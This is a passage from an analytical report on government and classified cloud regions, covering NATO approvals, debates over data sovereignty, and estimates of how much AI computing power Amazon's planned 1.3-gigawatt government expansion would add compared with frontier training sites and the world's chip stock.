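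| NATO training centre | Google | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | "Multi-million-dollar" | Contract announced November 2025 |
| Singapore, armed forces | Oracle | Unknown | Customer or partner (estimated) | Yes | Unknown | Supplier chosen; opening date unknown |
| Japan | Oracle in the lead | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, as planned | Unknown | No decision by July 2026 |

Google has four of the seven deals, Amazon two and Oracle one. Microsoft has the most named regions for American agencies but none of these deals.

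### Why the "NATO Restricted" approval adds no facilities

In September 2026 Amazon became the first cloud provider with approval to handle NATO Restricted information in every member state. NATO Restricted is the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels. The approval covers any AWS region in a NATO country, and there are 15 of those, so a careless reader could take it for 15 new classified regions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*, describes what happened:

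1. Amazon documented how its services meet D32, NATO's directive on keeping Restricted information in the public cloud.
2. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, part of the country's intelligence service, assessed the services against the directive.
3. NATO approved the findings and shared them with all its members.

Amazon didn't have to build anything for the NATO Restricted approval, because the approved services run in existing regions. D32 is about the public cloud, so the approval doesn't imply an air gap. It resembles the IL5 approvals that Google holds for its ordinary cloud. Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* that companies working with NATO can also use the regions for Restricted data.

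Customers still need accreditation for their own systems, and each government runs its own process. The alliance-wide approval gives customers a security assessment to start from, which Amazon says will save time and money.

The process did include a security evaluation of one region's data centres. After it, Spanish authorities approved Amazon's region in Aragón for Difusión Limitada, Spain's equivalent of NATO Restricted. But that region was already open too. Adding all 15 regions to the seven deals would give a total of 22, more than two-thirds of which would be ordinary commercial regions.

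A tender that NATO published in June, *Secure Cloud Service* (2026), could produce a new classified facility. It is for two prototypes that can hold data up to NATO Secret outside the alliance's own premises. One would be physically air-gapped. The other would be part of a commercial cloud, isolated by encryption and by confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it. If the second design succeeds, Secret data could be held in a commercial data centre with no separate region to count.

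NATO expected to sign contracts in early September, for one year with two optional extensions, but the funding still needed approval. The prototypes count as "planned" until NATO confirms an award.

### The sovereignty dispute

Governments and suppliers call many of these clouds "sovereign", meaning that the customer's country controls them. Critics doubt this, mainly because American authorities might be able to obtain the data or stop the service.

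The worry about data focuses on the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. With a warrant or another valid legal order, American authorities can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it possesses or controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Therefore, keeping the data in Britain or Australia doesn't put it out of those authorities' reach.

Local staff don't solve this problem either if they work for an American company. They might refuse to comply because their country's secrecy laws forbid it, but the company would then face conflicting legal demands. Local staff are more useful for preventing foreign administrators from reading or copying secret files.

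Local encryption keys are more useful against the CLOUD Act. If only the customer holds the keys, the supplier can hand over only encrypted data. The protection is weaker when the supplier's staff run the machines, because the keys don't normally encrypt data in a running model's memory.

Disconnected operation gives the best protection when the customer also runs the cloud in its own building, because the supplier then has no copy of the data and no connection through which to fetch one. The German arrangement and Oracle's isolated regions fit this description. Australia's Top Secret cloud and the British defence cloud fit it less well, because Amazon will run the Australian cloud and Google will manage the British one.

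Even so, a US warrant for an ally's military secrets seems unlikely. Some buyers also want closer ties with the US. The Australian government gave "deeper collaboration with the United States" as one reason for its Top Secret cloud.

The risk of losing the service is harder to dismiss. Roderich Kiesewetter, a German member of parliament, compares the Bundeswehr's Google cloud to the American F-35 fighter jets that Germany is buying, which depend on the US for maintenance and updates. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens warns that a military system could be blocked, much as the International Criminal Court prosecutor's Microsoft email account reportedly was after US sanctions. Arne Schönbohm, a former head of Germany's cyber security agency, wants Germany to use domestic companies such as SAP or the Schwarz Group instead.

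Google's Marianne Janik replied that the Bundeswehr's system is completely sealed off. BWI's head, Frank Leidenberger, said that it has no direct connection to Google and that BWI checks updates carefully before installing them. *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a letter from Google in the German parliament's lobbying register, says the air-gapped cloud in principle works without updates.

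These replies deal well with the fear of a remote shutdown. Google can't switch off machines it can't reach, and trained local operators could keep them running. Checking updates also reduces the risk of hidden malicious code, though even a careful check can miss some.

The replies are less convincing on long-term dependence, which local keys don't reduce. A cloud without updates would keep working, but it would get no fixes for newly discovered flaws and no new AI models. An air gap makes those flaws harder to exploit, but an attacker could still reach them through an insider or an infected storage device. Oracle's customers would be in a similar position, since Oracle provides their update packages and designs the hardware. Disconnected operation gives a government time to find a replacement, but Washington keeps some leverage.

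Amazon offers a different service for European data that doesn't need an air gap. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), an Amazon-sponsored article, promotes the service as giving EU organisations data residency (their data stays in the region) and operational independence. Independent operations could help if the link to the United States failed. Data residency does not by itself resolve the CLOUD Act objection, because an American company still owns the service.

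The dispute goes beyond secret data. In June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called Britain's dependence on foreign technology a weakness that adversaries could exploit, and said the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with relying on a few large suppliers. However, IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reports that Europe's defence industry is uneasy about EU plans to rely less on American suppliers for sensitive work.

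### European and Chinese suppliers

European companies can win large government cloud contracts, at least for civilian work. Germany has split its federal AI cloud between two groups, cloudmagazin (2026) reported in May. Deutsche Telekom's T-Systems, together with SAP, has about 70% of the work. The IT company SVA leads the other group, which uses data centres belonging to Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology arm. The government awarded the contract only after Google and its partner Adesso withdrew their legal challenges, cloudmagazin (2026) reported in June.

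That cloud is for public administration, and there is no public sign that it will hold Secret data. T-Systems offers to host and manage Google's air-gapped cloud for customers with stricter needs, according to Williams in *Ultra-secure, air-gapped Google Cloud*. A German company would run the service, but the software would still come from Google, so the service would still depend on American updates.

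French companies such as Thales also sell clouds to armed forces, but the number and size of their classified installations are unknown.

Chinese companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, sell cloud services to government bodies. The amount of classified work they host and the number of facilities they use for it are unknown. China's figure in any international count should therefore be "unknown", not zero.

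## Estimating how much AI computing power they hold

The number of regions gives almost no indication of how much computing power they hold. A small air-gapped region might contain ten racks of recent Nvidia hardware, each with 72 chips worth about 2.5 H100e apiece. Together they would provide about 1,800 H100e and draw roughly 1.3 megawatts. Amazon plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts, about a thousand times as much power, to its six government regions.

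The best evidence of a site's AI computing power would be the number and model of its chips, but suppliers rarely publish this for classified sites. Electrical power is the next best, because every chip needs it and engineers know roughly how much computing a gigawatt supports. Spending is the weakest guide, since it also covers land and buildings, and hardware prices change from year to year.

Outsiders can check a company's claims about its large commercial sites. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, measures the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images and compares the results with building permits (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). A researcher would have to find a classified region before doing the same there, and MeriTalk reported that Amazon gave no locations for its new government data centres. Where unclassified government servers share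 a hall with commercial ones, the same cooling equipment serves both, so measuring it doesn't reveal the government's share.

### Amazon's plan for 1.3 gigawatts

In November 2025 Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government agencies. It said it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, and start construction in 2026. The new data centres will use Nvidia chips and Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

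Amazon has disclosed both the $50 billion and 1.3 gigawatt figures, but neither is a firm commitment. It plans to spend "up to" $50 billion, so it could spend half that and still be consistent with its announcement. Reports of the plan tend to omit this qualification. Washington Technology called it "a $50 billion investment the company made in November", although the same article quotes Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public sector business, saying "up to" and describing 1.3 gigawatts as a goal.

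Amazon gave no completion date. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) reports that the sites will "ultimately" add 1.3 gigawatts, which could mean 2028 or well into the 2030s.

How Amazon will split the new capacity between the three kinds of region is also unknown. The split affects any estimate of classified AI capacity because GovCloud holds no classified AI, and Amazon's announcement is consistent with putting either one-tenth or nine-tenths of the new capacity there.

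Amazon also did not say whether the 1.3 gigawatts is IT power or total site power. It used "compute capacity" in one place, which suggests IT power, and "AI and supercomputing capacity" in another. Route Fifty's *AWS to invest $50B in AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government customers* (2025) reported the figure as "electricity generation", which would mean the output of power stations rather than the capacity of computers.

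Amazon may use part of the 1.3 gigawatts for "supercomputing", which can include scientific simulations that run mainly on ordinary processors. These processors add very little to an H100e total, so any power used for such simulations would have to be subtracted from the AI estimate.

Some users won't be government agencies. AWS (2026) says the new infrastructure is for agencies and "technology partners", and its sales material also targets universities and defence companies.

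### What Amazon had built by December 2026

The amount of new capacity in service by December 2026 is unknown. In June, Levy still described the new capacity as a goal. In August, AWS mentioned the plan under the heading "Looking Ahead" in a post marking GovCloud's fifteenth anniversary. In its late October newsletter, AWS invited customers to a trade show in Chicago to learn how to reserve capacity in its new "AI and HPC Supercomputing Pods" (HPC is high-performance computing). Taking reservations suggests that some pods are ready or nearly ready, but none of these statements identifies a site that has opened or gives a figure in megawatts.

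Construction times make it very unlikely that Amazon had finished. The large commercial sites that Epoch AI tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The one-year figure is xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. Amazon could go faster by building several smaller sites at once, but the classified ones would also need accreditation before they could hold secret data.

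Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and the entire government plan is less than a quarter of that. Capacity is scarcer, as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would be unable to meet all its customers' demand in 2026 and probably in 2027. The government regions are therefore competing with commercial customers for chips and power.

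The 1.3 gigawatts would come on top of whatever the regions already have. AWS (2026) gave one clue to the existing stock in a notice posted in June. GovCloud customers can now reserve clusters of one to 64 servers, with Nvidia's B200 chips in either region or its newer B300 chips in the eastern one. Each server has eight chips, so the largest cluster has 512, or about 1,200 H100e. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead and keep a cluster for up to six months. AWS suggests using the clusters for short training runs, adapting existing models or surges in inference.

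This is good evidence that GovCloud has modern AI chips, but weak evidence of how many. The 64-server limit may just be a sales rule, so AWS could have dozens of such clusters, or it could struggle to find 64 free servers at once. The notice doesn't cover the Secret and Top Secret regions, where the number of AI chips is unknown.

### Converting gigawatts into H100e

OpenAI is the best available company to base the conversion on, because its power and chips are both reasonably well understood. It disclosed that the data centres it rents had a total electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses that figure, the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of old and new chips to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported $16 billion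 spending on cloud computing in 2025 and plausible rental prices, and got a broadly similar number.

The basic calculation has two steps:

1. 1.7 million H100e divided by 1.9 gigawatts is about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt.
2. 0.9 million multiplied by 1.3 gigawatts is about 1.2 million H100e.

This assumes that Amazon's government data centres will have the same mix of chips as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025. They will probably have newer ones, which do more calculations with the same power. Newer chips quickly raised OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt, from 0.5 million H100e at the end of 2023 (about 100,000 H100e on 0.2 gigawatts) to almost 0.7 million a year later (about 400,000 H100e on 0.6 gigawatts) and 0.9 million at the end of 2025.

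Those averages include OpenAI's older chips, whereas Amazon is building from scratch. A fairer comparison is with what OpenAI added during 2025, which was 1.3 gigawatts and 1.3 million H100e, or one million H100e per gigawatt, assuming OpenAI retired few chips that year. The equivalent figure for 2024 is 0.75 million, so the computing power per gigawatt of new capacity rose by about a third in a year. If that rate continued, chips installed in 2027 would supply almost 1.8 million H100e per gigawatt, and Amazon's plan would come to 2.3 million H100e. This trend rests on only two points, both based on heavily rounded numbers, so it is better used as a high case than as a forecast.

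The total could be lower if the government plan uses Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had Trainium2 chips totalling about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. It had earlier forecast that the campus would pass one gigawatt of total power in January 2026. These figures suggest about 500,000 H100e per gigawatt, which would give 650,000 for the government plan. The comparison is rough, because the campus may have missed that date or had power available before the chips arrived. Newer versions of Trainium should also provide more computing power per gigawatt.

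OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is total power, so the ratio of 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt already allows for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI finds that a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, though an efficient site might manage 1.2. Dividing Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts by 1.3 to get one gigawatt of IT power, and then applying the ratio to get 0.9 million H100e, would therefore subtract the overheads twice.

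If Amazon's figure is also total power, the estimate needs no correction. If it is IT power, the sites will draw about 1.7 gigawatts in total, and the estimate rises to 1.5 million H100e. With an overhead ratio of 1.2, it would rise to 1.4 million instead.

| Assumption | H100e per gigawatt | Result for 1.3 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Same ratio as Amazon's Trainium2 campus | 0.5 million | 0.65 million |
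| OpenAI's mix of chips at the end of 2025 | 0.9 million | 1.2 million |
| Only the chips OpenAI added in 2025 | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |
| OpenAI's 2025 mix, if 1.3 gigawatts is IT power | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| New chips in 2027, if the trend continues | 1.8 million | 2.3 million |

The table estimates what Amazon would have if it completed the whole plan and used all the power for AI. About 1.2 million H100e is a sensible central figure. Combining the two highest assumptions, new chips in 2027 and 1.3 gigawatts of IT power, would give 3 million.

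The classified regions could receive far less than the full 1.2 million H100e. If a tenth of the capacity goes to the Secret and Top Secret regions, they will gain about 120,000 H100e, and if half does, they will gain about 600,000. Amazon has given no basis for choosing between these figures, so an estimate for classified AI should show the range rather than use the full total.

### What the budget implies

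Dividing $50 billion by 1.3 gigawatts gives about $38 billion per gigawatt. In November 2025, the month Amazon announced its plan, Epoch AI estimated that a large AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Computer hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and most of the rest goes on the building, land, and electrical and cooling equipment. The cost per gigawatt of total power is closer to $30 billion, because some of that power goes to cooling rather than to expensive servers.

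At those prices, 1.3 gigawatts of total power would cost about $39 billion, well below Amazon's ceiling, while 1.3 gigawatts of IT power would cost about $57 billion, which exceeds it. The lower estimate of 1.2 million H100e is therefore more plausible than the 1.5 million that IT power would imply.

Trainium chips may cost Amazon less than Nvidia's, which would let its $50 billion budget buy more computing power. But secure buildings and duplicate sites could cost more than Epoch AI's commercial examples, and hardware has become more expensive since Amazon set the budget. Millward reports that inflated prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's capital spending forecast for 2026.

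If Amazon spent only $25 billion, it could buy about 0.65 gigawatts at $38 billion per gigawatt. With OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips, that would be about 0.6 million H100e.

### The 100,000 chips for federal "AI factories"

In August 2026 Amazon and Nvidia agreed to equip "federal AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, according to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). Chip counts for government use are rarer than power figures. If each GPU is worth 2.5 H100e, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips roughly are, the total is 250,000 H100e. At around 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, they would need about 200 megawatts. A newer generation of chips than Blackwell would raise both numbers.

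The 2 million in the headline is the number of additional Nvidia GPUs that Amazon plans to install across its whole cloud in 2027 and 2028, for AI companies and other businesses as well as governments. Counting them all as federal capacity would give a figure twenty times too high.

It is unclear where the 100,000 chips will go, when they will arrive and whether they belong to the $50 billion plan. The federal factories' name suggests that they may be the same product as AWS AI Factories. Amazon installs these in customers' own data centres, and customers have been able to run Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on them since December 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). If the federal factories are the same product, the chips may sit in agencies' own buildings, outside Amazon's six regions.

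In that case the 100,000 chips would be additional to the 1.3 gigawatts, and the combined estimate would be about 1.45 million H100e. If they are part of the plan, the estimate stays at 1.2 million, because adding them would count them twice. Until Amazon or Nvidia clarifies this, the chips should have their own line and stay out of the total.

All these estimates are for Amazon alone, and they can't be extended to other suppliers by counting regions. Amazon's plan averages about 217 megawatts for each of its six regions. Microsoft has at least ten regions, so the same average would give it about 2.2 gigawatts. But that calculation assumes that Microsoft's regions are as large as Amazon's will be after an expansion that has barely begun, and that both companies devote the same share of their power to AI. Microsoft, Google and Oracle each need an estimate based on their own power, chips or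 spending.

### Government supercomputers and machines on public land

A total for government cloud regions should exclude several other kinds of AI capacity connected to the US government, most importantly the Energy Department's supercomputers. El Capitan, for example, simulates nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The government owns it, and no cloud company rents it out. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each with roughly the same peak speed as an H100, so it counts as about 44,000 H100e.

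That conversion is more accurate when it starts from the chips than from supercomputer rankings, because the rankings are based on high-precision arithmetic, which is much slower than the arithmetic AI models need. El Capitan's ranked speed is about 1.8 exaflops, or 1.8 billion billion calculations per second. Dividing that by the H100's peak speed for AI gives fewer than 2,000 H100e, which is more than twenty times too low.

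Ownership is less clear when a company builds the machine on the department's land. In October 2025, for example, the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. By the same conversion as before, that would be about 250,000 H100e. Solstice belongs in a separate column for public research computing. Oracle's involvement doesn't make it one of Oracle's government regions, and being at a national laboratory doesn't make it classified. It is also separate from Amazon's federal AI factories, which involve 100,000 Nvidia chips too.

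The same agency can appear in more than one column. The NNSA owns El Capitan, but its new cloud for nuclear weapons data comes from AWS. Amazon says it is also giving scientists at the national laboratories access to its own chips and to frontier models, and it is working with Idaho National Laboratory on a digital replica of a small nuclear reactor. Capacity is counted by where the chips are and who runs them, so the computing a laboratory uses on Amazon's cloud is part of Amazon's capacity, even if the scientists work near a government supercomputer.

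In June 2026 Amazon offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, available until October 2030, for moving their older systems to AWS. The credits may well lead the agencies to use more of the classified regions, but adding them to the $50 billion would count a discount as new hardware.

Military land is the easiest of these to misinterpret. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military Bases* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army invited proposals for commercial data centres and power plants at nine of its bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. Companies, public bodies and non-profits can all apply for a long-term lease. The Army prefers projects that combine a data centre with its own power supply, and won't consider a data centre alone.

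The Army would lease out the land but wouldn't necessarily use the data centres built on it. A developer could build one at Fort Hood and rent every chip in it to a commercial AI company, and those chips wouldn't count as government capacity. A data centre on any of the nine bases would count only if its operator reserved it, or a defined part of it, for government work. For now, all nine bases count as zero, because the offer came too late in the year to have added any computing power by December.

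## Comparing that power with the sites that train frontier models

If Amazon finishes its government plan, it will add 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, roughly as much as the biggest single site that trains frontier models today. The new capacity will be about a quarter of what forecasters expected OpenAI or Anthropic to have by the end of 2026, and between 2% and 6% of the world's AI computing power, depending on the date of the world total. These comparisons leave out the other suppliers, whose government capacity is unknown.

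### The largest training sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 946 megawatts. Stargate Abilene, Oracle's Texas site for OpenAI, has 824 megawatts, close to the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

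Colossus 2 has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data centers* now lists it first, at 1,246 megawatts, and also estimates the computing power of each site. All the figures in this table are estimates.

| Site | Users | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1.48 million | 1.2 million |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 0.82 million | 0.8 million |
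| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 1.02 million | 1.2 million |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 0.77 million | 1.1 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 0.77 million | 1.2 million |

New Carlisle has about a quarter more electrical power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, measured in H100e, because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium chips.

Several sites will become much larger. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, the largest planned size in the November ranking, and New Carlisle should reach 1,925 megawatts the same year. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished, so the ranking leaves out some larger announced projects. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes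 one that would be several times the size of the Wisconsin site.

Each of these sites also does work other than training. One site can run many jobs at once, and in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an estimation process that starts with news reports, permits and satellite images. An AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

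1. Researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, which gives the amount of heat the site can remove.
2. They divide that by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is IT power.
3. They compare it with other evidence, such as air-quality permits, which list the number and size of the diesel generators.
4. They convert power into H100e using the chips at the site. If nobody has disclosed the chips, they assume the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier.

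When the number and type of chips are public, Epoch AI multiplies the chip count by the power each chip's server needs. This method is more reliable than measuring fans.

The method worked well for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, where seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The first estimate for Microsoft's Wisconsin site was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

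Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Abilene's range goes up to about 1,150 megawatts, so the order of the top three sites in November is uncertain.

The method would probably work less well on Amazon's government regions. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. If Amazon uses that design for a classified region, a researcher who found the building would learn little about what it holds. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing power, so a site's absence from it is weak evidence that the site is small.

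### Amazon's plan against one site

The ranking uses IT power, and Amazon hasn't said whether its 1.3 gigawatts is IT power or total power. If it is total power, the plan includes 1.0 to 1.1 gigawatts of IT power, about the same as New Carlisle. If it is IT power, the plan is about 25% larger than New Carlisle and slightly larger than Colossus 2. Either way, the plan is roughly half the planned size of Microsoft's Wisconsin site.

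Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts could more plausibly refer to IT power than the previous section suggested. Epoch AI now estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, down from $44 billion in November 2025. At that price, 1.3 gigawatts of IT power would cost about $49 billion, just under Amazon's $50 billion ceiling. The estimate of 1.5 million H100e therefore deserves nearly as much weight as the central estimate of 1.2 million.

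In H100e, the central estimate is about 80% of Colossus 2, slightly more than Abilene and almost 50% more than New Carlisle. The gap with New Carlisle comes from the chips, because the central estimate assumes mostly Nvidia hardware. If Amazon instead installed Trainium chips at New Carlisle's present ratio, the plan would come to between 0.85 and 1.0 million H100e. The previous section's low case of 0.65 million was based on older figures for New Carlisle.

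The plan will also look smaller next to the largest sites by the time Amazon completes it. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the difference comes from better chips. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. Even with chips from 2027, Amazon's whole plan would provide about 2.3 million H100e, less than two-thirds of Hyperion's projected capacity.

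### Amazon's plan against one company

Amazon's plan covers six regions, so it is fairer to compare it with a frontier developer's total power across its many sites. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts is 22% to 26% of either company's forecast total.

Anthropic later gave a lower figure for itself in its amended share-sale filing of 2 November. The company expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026). Amazon's plan is up to 37% of the 2026 figure and about 19% of the 2027 target. The 2027 comparison is more useful because Amazon is very unlikely to finish before the end of that year.

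Comparing against an old total for OpenAI makes the government look much bigger. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and 1.3 gigawatts is 68% of that. But OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and 1.3 gigawatts would be 13% of that or less.

The same problem affects comparisons in H100e. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 are:

| Developer | H100e in use (estimated) | 90% range |
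|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The capacity Amazon plans to build would match what Anthropic used in December 2025, but Anthropic should have several times as much by the time Amazon finishes.

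The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide at the time, so the five used 38% to 51% of the total. It judges that their share was probably less than half. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. Much of the world's AI computing power therefore belongs to neither governments nor frontier developers. Other companies use it for recommendation systems, image generation, open models and similar work.

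### Amazon's plan against the world

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e. Dividing the planned 1.2 million by 20 million gives 6%.

Epoch AI estimates that the world stock roughly tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. Another tripling would bring it to 60 million by the end of 2026, and Amazon's planned 1.2 million would then be 2% of it. Amazon will finish that capacity in 2028 or later, so comparing it with the 2025 stock overstates its share, and even the end of 2026 is too early a date for the comparison.

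The number of chips sold also differs from the number operating. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is meant to count chips that are ready for installation, some of which will not be running yet, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. If only 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, the share would be 7.5% instead of 6%.

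Epoch AI's site data provides a rough check on the growth assumption. The 99 sites in the data have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the five largest average about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt. If that ratio held for all 99, they would have about 17 million H100e. Dividing by the 46% coverage gives about 37 million operating worldwide in early December 2026. Uncertainty in the coverage alone allows anything from 22 to 57 million, but the middle of the range suggests the operating stock a little more than doubled during the year.

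| Planned addition | World stock | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million H100e | 16 million operating, end of 2025 (estimated) | 7.5% |
| 1.2 million H100e | 20 million sold by end of 2025 (estimated) | 6% |
| 1.2 million H100e | 37 million operating, December 2026 (rough estimate) | 3% |
| 1.2 million H100e | 60 million sold by end of 2026, if the stock triples | 2% |
| 2.3 million H100e, with 2027 chips | 180 million sold by end of 2027, if it triples again | 1.3% |

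Both numbers change in the last row because a later date means newer chips and a larger world stock. Dividing the 2.3 million from that row by the 20 million from 2025 would give almost 12%, about nine times too high. It is safest to use the same date for the chips Amazon would install and for the world stock, and to treat the share as a projection whenever the stock is one.

The classified share is smaller still, at 0.2% to 1% of a stock of 60 million H100e, based on the previous section's range of 0.12 to 0.6 million H100e for the Secret and Top Secret regions.

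These percentages measure only Amazon's planned addition, because the computing power that government clouds already hold is unknown.

### Why the regions can't train as one cluster

Adding the regions together is reasonable when measuring their share of the world's AI capacity, but it exaggerates the size of the model they could train. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the work and combine their results before the next step. If the link between two groups of chips is slow, both groups spend much of their time waiting.

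Companies are getting better at training over long distances. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 on several supercomputers and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls training across buildings and campuses a growing focus for the industry. However, Epoch AI says that networking several campuses into one cluster is uncommon and that companies have demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

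Government regions also face a security barrier that better long-distance training methods won't remove. A training run across GovCloud and a Top Secret region would need a fast, permanent two-way connection between them, which would destroy the air gap. A cross-domain solution can pass a finished set of weights into a classified region, because operators can inspect the file and send it once, but inspecting every exchange in a training run would be far too slow.

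Two regions at the same classification level could share a network more easily, but Amazon's two Top Secret regions are far apart and back each other up. Using both for one training run would use up some of that backup capacity, and other agencies would still need chips for their own work.

If Amazon divided 1.2 million H100e equally among its six regions, each would gain 200,000. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large site, had about that much in February 2025, when it was the largest in the world, but 200,000 is only 14% of what Colossus 2 had by December 2026. A region may also have three or more availability zones, and an even split among three would leave about 67,000 H100e in each.

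A cluster of 200,000 H100e could still be useful for training. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If that ratio still holds, a company with a supercomputer the size of Colossus 2 would need about 150,000 H100e for its largest run. One region could supply that if it did nothing else, but it would have little left for the many experiments that developers run before the final training run.

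### The public sector's share over time

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's leading AI machines. Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. The private share rose from less than 40% to about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership or funding.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" uses a dataset of about 500 systems, compiled from company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and thousands of automated web searches, and checked by hand. A system qualified if it had AI chips on one campus and at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. The paper gives the total peak performance of the systems operating at each date, broken down by owner.

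The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the percentages are approximate, but the direction of the change is much more certain. Governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, so the private share may be higher than 80%. Classified systems are an exception, but they would have to be enormous to reverse the trend.

The study is a poor guide to how much computing power governments can use, because it classifies that power by owner rather than by customer. If an agency rents chips in one of Amazon's Top Secret regions, they count as private. A project counts as mixed only if a government provides more than 25% of its funding. If Amazon completes its plan with its own money, the private share will therefore rise, even though agencies will have access to far more AI capacity.

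Small regions could be missing from the study. In March 2025 the leading system, Colossus 1, had about 200,000 H100e, so the study's 1% threshold was about 2,000. The ten-rack region in the previous section, with 1,800 H100e, would have been too small to include.

The 15% isn't comparable with the 2% to 6% for Amazon's plan, because the study's public category includes universities and national laboratories and excludes most of what this report calls government cloud.

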